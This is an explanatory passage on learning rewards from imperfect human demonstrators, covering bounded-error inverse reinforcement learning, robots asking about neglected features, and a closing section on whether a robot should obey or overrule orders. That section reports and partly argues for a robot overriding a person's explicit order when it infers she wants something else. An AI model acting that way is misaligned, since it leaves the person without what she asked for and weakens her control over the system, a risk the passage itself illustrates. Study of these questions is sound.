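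A robot can also assume only that a person's mistakes are not too serious, without modelling them in detail. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that each demonstrator's expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most a known amount ε. The robot keeps every reward function that meets this condition. If several people demonstrate the same task, it keeps only the reward functions that meet the condition for all of them. With ε = 0, the condition is the same as Ng and Russell's condition for optimal behaviour. A larger ε allows more reward functions, and another demonstrator can only rule some out.

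Suppose someone chooses coffee 60% of the time and tea otherwise, and the rewards of the two drinks add up to 1. If coffee is worth r and is the better drink, this person loses 0.4 × (2r − 1) per choice on average. If tea is better, the average loss is 0.6 × (1 − 2r). If the average loss is at most ε = 0.1, r must lie between about 0.42 and 0.63. The robot can't tell which drink the person prefers, but coffee is safer to bring because the person would lose at most about 0.17 in reward, compared with 0.25 for tea.

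The person's errors can be random or biased, but ε must be at least as large as the loss they cause. If coffee's true value is 0.8, the person loses 0.24 per choice, so a limit of 0.1 excludes the true reward. Kim and colleagues assume that the true reward is never excluded. Their ε is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because no one can tell from a record of someone's choices how far those choices fall short of what the person wants.

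If some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their limits are small, the remaining rewards are provably close to those a perfect demonstrator would leave. The demonstrators may be enough together even if none of them is good at the whole task, but for every seriously wrong reward, at least one of them must have a limit tight enough to rule it out.

Kim and colleagues tested their method in a simulated 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the behaviour that was optimal under the true reward fell short of the best possible under the inferred reward. With their method, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With maximum-entropy IRL, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550. However, maximum-entropy IRL assumed β = 1 for everyone, and a fitted β might have narrowed the gap.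 In another test, a small language model learned to judge sequences of arithmetic steps from five simulated demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five tools. With all five demonstrators, it rated the correct sequence above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. Across tests with one to five demonstrators, it averaged 70%, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method.

Neither test used human demonstrators. The method also needs an extra rule for choosing a reward, because a constant reward satisfies every limit. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a much worse policy, such as random behaviour. If ε is unknown, they suggest starting with a generous value and tightening it while monitoring performance. A household robot can't easily do this, because measuring its performance requires knowing what the person wants.

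### Asking about what the person neglected

Once a robot has identified what it is uncertain about, it can ask. The robot built by Merker and colleagues asks when a feature varies widely between demonstrations. It judges whether the variation is unusually wide using simulations of people who care about the feature and people who ignore it. A language model first removes features that are unlikely to matter, such as the distance to an apple.

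Twelve people taught a real robot arm to carry a mug, all knowing that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and people. Before they gave new demonstrations, the robot either offered no guidance, showed the path it would take, or named the feature it was unsure of. The researchers measured how the new demonstrations changed the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the paths the robot ranked highest. The reward rose by 0.021 when the robot had named the feature, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when the robot had shown its path.

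Much of this gain came because the robot, after naming a feature, assumed a high β for it in the new demonstrations and a low β for the others. Without this weighting, the reward fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. With the weighting applied to all three kinds of request, the differences between them were no longer significant. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce people's reported workload, and only five of the 12 preferred it. Because the experimenters always supplied the right feature and had told participants that it mattered, the study doesn't show how well the robot can detect neglect in real people or distinguish it from indifference.

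Asking for more demonstrations makes more work for someone who has already found the task difficult. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows two paths and asks which one the person prefers. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes the weights of irrelevant features are close to zero. It then picks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most, so the two paths tend to differ in the neglected features. It can also ask the person to concentrate on those features.

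In simulations, this corrected starting point increased the reward by an average of 13% after five questions and 11% after ten, compared with the standard method. Merker and colleagues then had 12 people answer ten questions per task, with and without the corrected starting point and the explanations. Each significantly improved the inferred reward, and using both improved it more. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload people reported, but people didn't significantly prefer them. The experimenters again told the robot which features the person had neglected. If a robot had to identify these itself and wrongly flagged a well-taught feature, it would discard good evidence about that feature.

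If people concentrate only on the distance to the laptop, however, their answers don't show how much that distance matters compared with keeping the mug upright. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but the reward declined as the questions continued. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's focus as the robot learns, but leave open when and by how much.

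A robot can also choose the situation in which it asks for a demonstration. Villin and colleagues let their program pick the most informative of 100 mazes for each demonstration. When it picked the mazes from the start, it learned as much from 20 demonstrations as from 100 when it cycled through the mazes. It often picked mazes where the expert couldn't reach any goal. The simulated expert then moved at random, which showed that none of the reachable squares was better than another. A real person would probably search for a way through or give up, and the program could misinterpret either.

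### Obeying or overruling

People may also order a robot to do something they don't want. In 2017, Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a robot that always obeys with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants and does what it expects them to value most. They proved that the second robot does at least as well as the first on average if its model of the person is correct, and can do better if the person isn't perfectly rational. The second robot can always choose to obey, so it departs from an order only when it expects a better result.

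Suppose the woman values coffee 2 units more than tea and orders a drink every day with β = 1. She orders tea by mistake 12% of the time, so an obedient robot loses 0.24 units a day on average. Another robot assumes that her preference never changes and brings whatever she has ordered most often. Its expected daily loss falls to 0.08 by the third day and keeps falling after that.

Now suppose that on one day in five she has a cold and values tea 2 more than coffee. She still orders coffee on 73% of days. If the robot's list of features doesn't include colds, it keeps bringing coffee and does worse than the obedient robot. The table shows the average daily loss after many orders.

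| Robot | She always prefers coffee | She prefers tea when she has a cold |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Infers, but ignores colds | 0 | 0.40 |
| Infers, and takes colds into account | 0 | 0 |

In simulations, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that a robot whose model of the person is missing features can do worse than an obedient one. Adding unnecessary features is a milder error, because it mostly makes the robot obey for longer while it learns.

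Assuming a low β keeps the robot from reading too much into a person's mistakes, but it can also make the robot overrule orders she meant. Suppose the robot knows that she wants tea on one day in five and coffee on the rest, but can't tell which days. When she orders tea, the true β of 1 gives a 65% probability that she wants it, so the robot should bring it. If the robot assumes β = 0.5, the probability is only 40%, so it brings coffee every day and loses an average of 0.40 a day instead of the 0.24 it would lose with the true β.

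A robot can use the first order it receives to check its model of the person. If it acts on the single best-fitting reward, it should normally find a reward under which that order makes sense, because it has no earlier evidence against the order. If it can't, its features probably leave something out. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that robots should decide for themselves when to obey, but err on the side of obedience.

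Even an obedient robot would have to choose between the woman's morning order for tea and her evening order for coffee.
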